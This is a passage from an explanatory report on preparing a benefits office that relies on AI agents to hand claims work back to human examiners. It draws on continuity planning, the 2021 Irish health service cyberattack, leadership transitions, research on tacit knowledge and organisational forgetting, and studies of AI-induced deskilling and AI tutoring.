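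Migration means converting files to a newer format before the old software disappears. Each conversion can lose something, as Services Australia found when it changed word processors, so staff should keep the originals until they have compared a sample of them with the converted files.

Emulation leaves the file unchanged and imitates the old computer so that the original program still runs. It is useful for records that make sense only inside their program, but specialists have to maintain it. An emulator might have kept STAC usable if changes to newer machines had caused the fault, but it could not have supplied missing data. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is to keep a working copy of the model. That is possible when the weights are public or the contract provides them, but seldom when the model is commercial and the vendor has withdrawn it.

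Finally, the office should test whether people can still retrieve what it has stored. Once a year, an employee who didn't set up the archive could pick 300 closed claims and try to find the decision, the evidence and the reason in each. At ten minutes a claim, that takes 50 hours. Even if all 300 are readable, up to about 1 percent of the claims in a ten-year archive, or 25,000, could plausibly be unreadable. Old records tend to fail in batches, as the Australian returns did, so the employee should draw 30 claims from each year instead of 300 from the whole archive.

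The test should be run without the agents and, if possible, without the program staff normally use to look up old claims. A test that used STAC would have passed every year until STAC failed.

Storage is a small part of the cost. Ten years of text would take up about 550 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive, and two more copies in other buildings would cost little more. Scanned documents would need more space. Most of the money pays for staff to convert files, check samples and keep the explanations of codes up to date. Keeping medical files for longer also means more of them could be stolen, so the office should restrict access and delete claims when it no longer needs them for reviews or appeals.

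## What do continuity plans and leadership handovers show?

A benefits office that keeps its old claims readable still has to get people working from them. Governments regularly prepare for two similar changes: an emergency that cuts staff off from their building or computers, and an election that replaces an agency's leaders. In both cases, staff put together files for whoever takes over.

### Plans for working through an emergency

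Continuity of operations means keeping an agency's most important work going during a disruption. The main US rules are in the *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued for the whole executive branch. Each agency identifies its essential functions, the work it can't put off even in an emergency. It then maps the staff, equipment, data and sites that each function needs.

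An office could reasonably decide that paying existing claimants is essential and that new claims can wait a month. A hand-back has to cover both, so even a good continuity plan might omit most of the agents' work.

The agency also has to settle who is in charge. An order of succession lists, in order, at least three positions whose holders can step in when a leader is unavailable. A delegation of authority states in writing what a stand-in may decide, within what limits, and when that power begins and ends. New examiners would need delegations early, because if agents have issued every refusal for years, it may be unclear which employees can lawfully sign one. An order of succession is less dependable because it names posts instead of people, so it can look complete when every post on it is vacant.

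If staff can't use their normal site, some may move to another one nearby, or the agency can transfer the work and the legal authority for it to staff at a distant office, which is called devolution. The agency must keep a roster of people trained to take over, including substitutes, and train them every year. FEMA also suggests giving them desk guides and handbooks. Of these arrangements, devolution is the closest to handing AI-run work back to people, because those who receive the work may normally do something else.

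A separate part of the federal records regulations (36 CFR part 1223) covers essential records, which are those an agency needs in order to keep working in an emergency or to protect legal and financial rights. Emergency plans and delegations are examples of the first kind, and Social Security and retirement records are examples of the second. Each alternate site must have a packet that gives the exact location of every essential record, how to access it, the equipment needed to read it, and the specialists who can recover it if it is damaged. The benefits office's open claims would almost certainly qualify as essential records, but the agents' notes on closed claims might not.

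Under FEMA's model appointment letter, designated employees must start performing essential functions within 12 hours after their agency activates its continuity plan. Agencies must plan to keep the work going for at least 30 days, or until normal operations resume, and must also consider longer disruptions.

Twelve hours is realistic only because these employees already know the job. The model letter lists their "knowledge and expertise in performing these essential functions" as a reason for choosing them. The plans are mostly designed for trained people who are displaced for a few weeks, whereas in a hand-back the trained people may have left years ago. The directive lists staff unavailability as a possible reason to activate a plan and includes hiring and training replacements among the recovery tasks, but it has far more guidance on finding a new building than on finding a new workforce.

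Agencies must also hold exercises, every year for the functions that support the most critical national needs and every two years for their other essential functions. They have to confirm that the designated staff have the authority, training, equipment and data to do the work. But each agency chooses which continuity option to test. The benefits office could send its managers to another building, have them log in to the same agents from there, and probably pass without any person deciding a claim. To prepare for a hand-back, it would have to run the exercise without the agents.

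### Ireland's health service without computers

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services and has over 130,000 staff, had to work without its computers in 2021. Early on 14 May, criminals encrypted much of its network, and the HSE shut down all its IT to contain the attack. Staff immediately lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones.

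The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which drew on interviews with more than 190 people. It describes a service that kept going but did much less. On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced they were cancelling at least some services, though emergency care continued.

Staff wrote laboratory requests by hand and carried them to the lab, where colleagues typed them in. The results came back in much the same way. One hospital couldn't see its own appointments, so it relied on patients to arrive with their letters. Some cancer patients could not safely continue radiotherapy until a hospital took new images, because nobody could open their treatment plans. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, not knowing that the patient had already had the operation.

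Familiarity with paper made a large difference. According to PwC, services that still used paper records were arguably the best equipped to carry on. Community staff who used paper charts adapted quickly, but other employees had never worked on paper and risked missing information because the forms set it out differently. Even they had lost only their records and tools and still knew how to treat patients, whereas new examiners in a hand-back would have to learn the equivalent skills.

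The HSE's written plans helped less than they should have. Its emergency planning assumed that critical systems would stay available, and the four maternity hospitals that used electronic records had prepared only for a short outage. Staff often couldn't reach recovery instructions because nobody had printed them. The HSE also had no ready list of which systems to restore first, so staff and vendors had to compile one during the crisis, partly from knowledge that nobody had written down. The lack of such a list also slowed recovery after the Daejeon fire.

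The attackers released a decryption key after six days, which probably made the recovery much shorter. Even so, about half the applications were still down a month after the attack. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports that restoring service took 130 days, compared with an average of 70 for such incidents. American plans must cover at least 30 days, less than a quarter of the time this recovery took.

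The paperwork took even longer. Staff had given many patients temporary record numbers and later had to match them to the permanent ones. Some sites hired extra people to type in the paper records, some of which were likely to be duplicates, incomplete or wrong. This work was unfinished when PwC reported in December.

PwC could not establish how much the attack harmed patients. The backlog of paper left gaps in the data, and the pandemic and staff shortages were affecting care at the same time, so the lack of a figure is no evidence that the harm was small. The attack also affected people outside the hospitals. Parents of newborns waited longer for child benefit because birth registration depended partly on HSE email.

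### A sudden stop in the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office's vendor cuts off the agents without notice. Twenty employees can still decide claims by hand, at five a day each, but the office receives 1,000 new claims every working day.

| Time without agents | New claims | Claims decided by hand | Added to the 40,000 already open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (21 working days) | 21,000 | 2,100 | 18,900 |
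| 130 days (93 working days) | 93,000 | 9,300 | 83,700 |

The office can't prevent this backlog, but it can decide in advance which claims to handle first. If a tenth of new claimants are dying or have no other income, the 20 employees could just about keep up with those claims. They would need a written rule for recognising them and a way to pay people without the agents. The HSE similarly told its hospitals and clinics to concentrate on emergency, urgent and time-scheduled care.

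The employees should also record each decision in a form that the office can load into its systems later. Typing in 9,300 paper decisions at ten minutes each would take 1,550 hours.

Staff may hesitate to make decisions if they fear personal blame for mistakes made with incomplete files. A week after the Irish attack, doctors, nurses and midwives received a clinical indemnity. Before the agents stop, the benefits office could decide whether to give its staff similar protection.

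### When the leaders change

An election replaces an agency's top leaders and leaves most other staff in place. A US president makes more than 4,000 appointments, according to the *Agency Transition Guide* (2023), a handbook from the non-profit Partnership for Public Service. The Presidential Transition Act of 1963 requires agencies to prepare for the change, and a senior career official leads the preparation in each agency.

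For the 2024 election, *Guidance on Presidential Transition Preparations* (Miller and Whiteman, 2024) gave agencies until 13 September to have a succession plan for every senior political post. The act also directs agencies to make sure the career officials named in these plans are ready to lead temporarily (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Transitions*). A new administration can therefore start work before its own appointees arrive.

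Agencies also had to finish their briefing materials by 1 November. These cover at least the agency's organisation, budget, current leadership and dealings with Congress, and the five to ten most pressing operational matters facing the new team. The president-elect's review teams read them and meet agency staff. The version for those teams usually leaves out internal deliberations, although a separate agreement can give some members access to more. A newcomer who wants to know why the agency rejected an alternative policy would therefore probably have to ask someone after taking office.

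Miller and Whiteman tell agencies to develop guidance, where needed, on what political appointees must do with their records when they leave. The National Archives' *Annual Federal Records Management Reminders* (2026) refer agencies to separate guidance for appointees and senior officials, and to resources for agencies that are reorganising. But an official can leave a complete set of files without explaining any of them.

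British practice relies even more on permanent staff. By long-standing convention, ministers do not see the policy advice that officials gave to a previous government of a different party. The convention protects candid advice, and it works because the civil servants stay and can brief the new minister on the subject without handing over what they told the last one. If it applied to the benefits office's agents and examiners, it would withhold the papers that the examiners needed most.

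### Briefing books and conversation

*The 2024-25 Presidential Transition* (Monti, Blachman and Haddad, 2025), an evaluation published by the Partnership for Public Service, provides the best recent evidence on what incoming officials use. It calls the career officials who fill in for departing appointees "key sources of knowledge" and urges new teams to engage with them. Career transition directors valued that many members of the Trump team had worked in the same agencies during the first term. These members could renew trusted relationships, and they often asked second-order questions, which people ask when they already know the basics.

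This supports the common view that talking to career staff matters more than reading binders, but doesn't prove it. The evaluation relies on participants' reflections and public reporting, and it did not directly compare talking to staff with reading binders. Transition directors also credited good internal records of earlier transitions, which career officials had built up over many cycles and were often still there to use. About half the directors who served in 2020–21 had also led their agency's planning in 2016, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

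The Trump transition could be evidence that documents can make up for less time with current officials. Its review teams reached agencies only in mid-December, about six weeks later than they could have, yet the new administration issued executive orders at a record pace early on. It had detailed plans that outside policy groups had spent years preparing. But many of the people who drafted those plans joined the transition and could explain them. Monti and colleagues also warn that plans made without current officials' input can have blind spots.

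Within days of the inauguration, acting political leaders moved many senior career executives to posts they had not expected or prepared for. The resulting "confusion and chaos" shows how much an agency depends on having experienced people in the right jobs. These executives had management experience and working colleagues around them, while a newly hired examiner would have neither.

### A file for the benefits office

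An agency preparing for a hand-back could still borrow a good deal from both settings. The entries on the right are for the hypothetical office:

| Existing practice | Entry in the hand-back file |
|---|---|
| Essential functions | Pay current claimants, then decide claims from people who are dying or have no income, then the rest |
| Order of succession | Three posts that can take charge of claims, with the date someone last checked that each was filled |
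| Delegations of authority | Who may refuse a claim, who may approve a large back payment, and from when |
| Essential records packet | Where the open claims, rules and payment files are, and how to open them without the agents |
| Briefing book | The ten most urgent matters, such as 600 claims with a court deadline in the next two weeks |
| Trained roster | People who have decided real claims in the past year, and how to reach them |

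The office should print the file, since it may need a copy when its systems are down. Most entries would take a few weeks to write and little effort to keep current. But the office can fill the roster only if it still employs people who do the work.

A presidential briefing book can be short because the new leader inherits a staff who know how to run the agency. In a hand-back, the director may well stay, but the experienced staff are missing. A director can use a list of urgent matters to decide where to send people first, but those people can't learn from it how to weigh two medical reports.

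In the continuity directive, FEMA encourages agencies to distribute their work across several sites as a normal practice, so that they depend less on a rushed move in a crisis. The benefits office could similarly divide its work between AI agents and people, which would address this problem better than an emergency roster. Ten examiners could permanently decide 50 of each day's 1,000 claims, drawn at random. They would handle 12,500 claims a year, and in a hand-back each would have to train 19 others to reach the 200 examiners the office needs.

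This would cost ten salaries a year to prepare for a hand-back that might never happen. Claims would also be assigned at random to a person or an agent, so the office would have to check that the two groups of claimants were getting similar results. That comparison would help to expose hidden tendencies in the agents' decisions.

A yearly exercise would be much cheaper, and in Ireland some of the procedures that staff had rehearsed worked. But most were designed for the loss of a single system and could not last through a long outage. Services whose staff already worked on paper every day kept going most easily.

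## Can written records pass on know-how?

The Irish health workers who used paper every day had, in effect, already practised for the emergency. New examiners at the benefits office would not have practised, and whether their files could make up for that depends on how much of an experienced examiner's know-how is tacit, meaning hard to put into words.

### Unwritten or unwritable

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend out of a crowd but can't describe their friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it.

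Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons designers, have defined tacit knowledge in two ways. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* calls it knowledge that cannot be written down. Their more careful definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An office needs to know whether its unwritten knowledge could be written down. If nobody has noted which hospital takes two months to send its reports, somebody can do that this afternoon. If the knowledge can't be written down, the office has to keep a person who has it.

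The sociologist Harry Collins later divided unwritten knowledge into three kinds. Some stays unwritten only because people keep it secret, haven't noticed it, or don't realise that a newcomer lacks it. Some is physical skill, like balancing on a bicycle. The rest belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working among its members. Cycling through traffic, for instance, takes a sense of what drivers in that city are likely to do. Taber, reviewing Collins's 2010 book on the subject, writes that Collins sees individuals as parasites on knowledge that society holds.

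An examiner's job needs very little bodily skill. Much of what an examiner knows could be written down but hasn't been, while some of it is shared understanding within a community. For example, what counts as "good cause" for late evidence depends partly on what colleagues, appeal judges and the public currently think is reasonable.

### Lasers that would not work

The best-known study of the problem is Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 that it had built a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories trying to build their own, interviewed people at all of them, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't.

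Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several groups had tried and much had been published on the subject. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

One missing detail was the length of the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor held up near the electrode on a metal frame, so they built a frame too.

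Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another group found the electrodes impossible to make. But a British laboratory filed them roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Examiners reading the agents' records could likewise mistake unnecessary steps for essential ones. If the agents ran a dozen checks on every claim because checks took them almost no effort, examiners might not be able to tell from the records which two mattered.

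The study is weaker evidence about writing than it seems, because the physicists were competing and many did not want to teach their rivals. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The American group that used it still phoned its authors first, and changed its electrode material as a result.

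Visits often failed as well, because the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers and so could not have put everything another group needed to know in a handover document. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how Western laboratories took about 20 years to match Russian physicists' measurement of how long a small sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. They took so long partly because they lacked the Russians' know-how, such as how to support the crystal without absorbing its energy.

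### Copying a weapon

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of written instructions, because some governments had detailed ones and strong reasons to follow them. MacKenzie and Spinardi examine this history in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

The original designers badly underestimated the practical work. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of their hardest problems were in engineering rather than nuclear physics.

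A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The documents saved them some effort by letting them pursue fewer approaches at once, but they still had to repeat nearly all the calculations and experiments. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The British copy still took five years and ended up with a different design.

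MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers. By the late 1980s they had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they said a new colleague needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

The chapter acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. Designers who opposed a ban on nuclear tests had an interest in stressing how much they learned from testing. The total time each country took includes producing the nuclear material, so it does not show how long the design took. Three of the four countries that later went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States had. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, so the record does not suggest that newcomers are helpless without a teacher.

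An American experiment supports the same conclusion. The Livermore laboratory asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the bomb, which was the step the Soviet and British teams had struggled with most.

### Whether someone could have written it down

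A sceptic can fairly say that much of this knowledge had simply not been written down. Once physicists understood the problem, anyone could have added "Keep the wire short" to the instructions, which would have saved the next group months.

The sceptic is largely right about the laser, but somebody first had to find out which four words to write. The experts were badly placed to do that because they had never got it wrong. An office can look for such gaps deliberately by having a newcomer decide claims from the manual while an experienced examiner watches and notes every correction. Corrections that recur should be added to the manual.

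Collins makes a deeper argument that this process never ends. A teacher can give a pupil rules for solving an equation, but the pupil must already know how to use a symbol such as x. Anyone who tries to write out all the rules for using x ends up with something like a list of every past use, which doesn't determine how to use it next. "Good cause" works in much the same way. A manual can list hospital stays, floods and postal strikes, but a claimant may then give a reason it doesn't cover, such as a dog destroying the form.

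In practice the manual does not have to be complete, because new examiners already know about hospitals, unreliable cars and implausible excuses. They have learned most of what Collins calls community knowledge long before they start the job, which makes benefit claims easier to hand over than laser building. They still lack knowledge specific to the office, such as how much benefit of the doubt it gives, but they can learn much of that from past cases with explanations.

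### How fast an organisation forgets

Economists have tried to measure how quickly know-how disappears when an organisation stops using it. They call this organisational forgetting and usually describe it with a simple formula:

> K_t = λK_(t−1) + q_t

K_t is the organisation's stock of experience this month, K_(t−1) is last month's stock, and q_t is this month's new output. The fraction λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If a shipyard has 100 ships' worth of experience, keeps 75 percent of it and builds ten more ships, its new stock is 85. Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers look for the value of λ that best explains how much labour the yard needed as it built more ships.

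The classic case of lost know-how comes from the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships in large numbers during the Second World War. In 1990 Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that the yards lost up to a quarter of their experience every month. At the highest rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep about 3 percent of its experience (0.75^12).

Later work found much slower forgetting. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used original records from the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, gives a second-hand figure for this work, quoted from a writer named Hidalgo, of a 3 to 6 percent loss a month. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* similarly reports that, in aircraft production, shortages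 of labour and parts explain much of a rise in costs that economists had blamed on forgetting.

The difference between these estimates is enormous for an office that stops deciding claims:

| Experience kept each month | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 3 percent | Almost none |
| 94 percent | 48 percent | 2 percent |
| 97 percent | 69 percent | 16 percent |
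| 100 percent | All | All |

The five-year column extrapolates the formula well beyond its evidence, because the shipyards were working nearly all the time. Still, it suggests that even slow forgetting would leave little know-how after several years of work by agents. An office that could easily hand work back to people after one year might find it very hard after five.

The formula also treats the organisation as one memory, so it can't distinguish people who leave from people who stay but lose skill from lack of practice. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separated the two causes in data on ambulance companies and found sizeable decay in workers' own skills. Keeping experienced examiners on the payroll to supervise the agents would therefore not be enough to preserve their skills if they never decided a claim. Ten examiners who decided claims every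 day would produce only a small share of the office's old output, but each would keep a full set of skills.

### When experienced staff leave

Schools in Brazil offer some of the best evidence on staff turnover in government. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won, which should otherwise be much alike. A change of party led towns to replace more of their school staff, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. There was no such fall at schools in the same towns outside the mayor's control.

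The larger effect would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The loss is modest, but the new staff worked in functioning schools and had other teachers to ask. The study also can't separate the effect of lost know-how from the disruption of changing staff, or from any effect of mayors appointing less able people.

The IRS lost staff on a much larger scale. According to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), 17,047 employees, about 17 percent of the workforce, left in 2025 through resignation and early retirement programmes. The spring filing season went normally because the agency required processing and customer service staff who took these offers to stay until it ended. Afterwards, paper returns took longer to process, averaging 36 days at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, up from 27 a year earlier. Officials partly blamed the loss of experienced employees.

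Having fewer people could account for most of the slowdown, so it can't be put down to lost skill alone. The return-processing unit lost about 17 percent of its people, mostly at the end of June. That alone would cut working time by roughly 10 percent over the five and a half months that GAO compared, and the number of paper returns that IRS staff processed fell by just under 10 percent. Staff worked more overtime, which complicates the comparison. The government shutdown that autumn then sent home more than 70 percent of the unit, and by December the stock of individual paper returns had reached 294,000, up from about 52,000 a year earlier.

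A clearer sign of lost skill comes from the unit that guards against identity theft and fraudulent tax credits. MeriTalk, reporting on the same audit, says the unit is so short of staff that junior employees are doing the jobs of senior colleagues who left. GAO warned that the agency might be less prepared to spot fraud, though it did not measure any decline.

Rehiring proved unreliable at the IRS, which dismissed more than 7,300 probationary employees in February 2025 and tried to reinstate them in May. Sixty percent, or nearly 4,400, either did not return or left through the resignation programmes. Only three months had passed, though being fired may have put many of them off. Retired examiners might feel more loyalty to the benefits office, but after several years some would be too old or ill to return and others would be out of practice. The IRS did later rehire some of those who had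 resigned or retired early, so a call for volunteers is worth making, but the benefits office can't rely on it alone.

### Skills that fade while AI does the work

People can also lose skill while still in the job if AI does part of it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancer in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

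The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. But the doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and were still practising. An examiner who only approves the agents' decisions would have even less chance to keep up a skill.

AI can also stop newcomers from acquiring a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers, mostly junior, complete a task with an unfamiliar programming tool. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who had not. Among those who used the assistant, the ones who asked it to explain things did much better than the ones who had it write the code.

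The sample was small and the quiz came straight after the task, so the result may not hold over months of work. But it suggests a simple precaution. Staff who review agents' decisions could write down their own decision on some claims before seeing the agents' answer.

### What manuals leave out about casework

Research on front-line officials describes the knowledge that an office's manual is likely to omit. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that officials with too many cases and too little time invent routines and shortcuts, which become the policy the public experiences. Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2003), in *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, collected workers' stories about their jobs. The workers often judged what sort of person was in front of them and bent the rules for people they thought deserved it.

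An office should pass on only some of this know-how. Phoning a particular clinic instead of writing to it might be a good shortcut, but doubting claimants who seem too well dressed would be a bad one. Apprentices absorb both kinds from a mentor without noticing the difference. Writing shortcuts down is worth the effort even where it can't capture everything, because the official who does it may see that a shortcut is unlawful or unfair.

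### Sorting an examiner's tasks

The office can sort tasks with a simple trial. Some newcomers get only the files, others also get practice claims with marked answers, and a third group also works beside an experienced examiner. If the first group does a task as well as the third, the files are enough. The likely results for the benefits office would be:

| Task | What a trainee needs | What an AI tutor could add |
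|---|---|---|
| Calculate income, apply a limit, find a deadline | Files | Quick answers, with the rule cited |
| Release an urgent payment | Files and one rehearsal | A reminder of the next step |
| Weigh two conflicting medical reports | Practice claims | Many versions of a claim with one fact changed |
| Notice a report copied from a template | Practice claims | Copied reports hidden among genuine ones |
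| Judge "good cause" for late evidence | Practice claims, then discussion with colleagues | Arguments for the other side |
| Interview a confused or frightened claimant | A mentor | A simulated claimant to practise on first |
| Sense that a routine claim needs a supervisor | A mentor | Past claims where someone should have asked |

An office would gain most from good records in the middle rows of the table, because trainees can practise on old claims. Adjudicators elsewhere have huge archives but still need training. Chess grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas by solving puzzles.

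The first row needs a qualification, because staff who can follow a written calculation may still not notice when the result looks wrong. Australia's pension staff had little training in spotting such errors. Staff also need to work some examples by hand.

### What an AI tutor would change

An AI tutor, a model that teaches from the office's files instead of deciding claims, could let trainees learn from those files much of what they would otherwise have to learn through practice. It can turn old claims into exercises and respond to each trainee's answers. While experienced staff are still employed, it could also show them two similar claims with different outcomes and prompt them to explain the difference. Their answers would record some knowledge that nobody had thought to write down.

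Whether an AI assistant harms learning depends a great deal on its design. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two versions of a GPT-4 assistant on nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but when they later took an exam without it, they did 17 percent worse than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers, instead of simply handing over answers, raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the harm. Even so, students who used it did not do noticeably better in the exam than classmates who had no assistant, so high practice scores are poor evidence of learning.

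For the benefits office, this means testing trainees with the tutor switched off. Experienced officials should also write the answers the tutor uses for marking. If those answers came from the agents' notes, the tutor would teach trainees to discount the warehouse worker's old examination and never mention the two weeks in the shop. An office that distrusts its agents should use a model from another company, and one that has to stop using AI altogether could print the exercises in advance.

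A language model may have some community knowledge, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing. It can probably distinguish a plausible excuse from an absurd one. But it would have no information about what this office's appeal judges have recently begun to reject unless somebody put that in the files, and it can't sit in on a difficult interview and notice that the trainee has stopped listening.

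A tutor would help most by saving the mentors' time. If the six reviewers discussed 200 practice claims with each of 194 trainees, at ten minutes a claim, each reviewer would need nearly 1,100 hours, but a 90-day handover has only about 500 working hours. If a tutor handled those discussions, the reviewers could spend all their time on interviews and hard cases, which would give each trainee about 16 hours with an experienced examiner.
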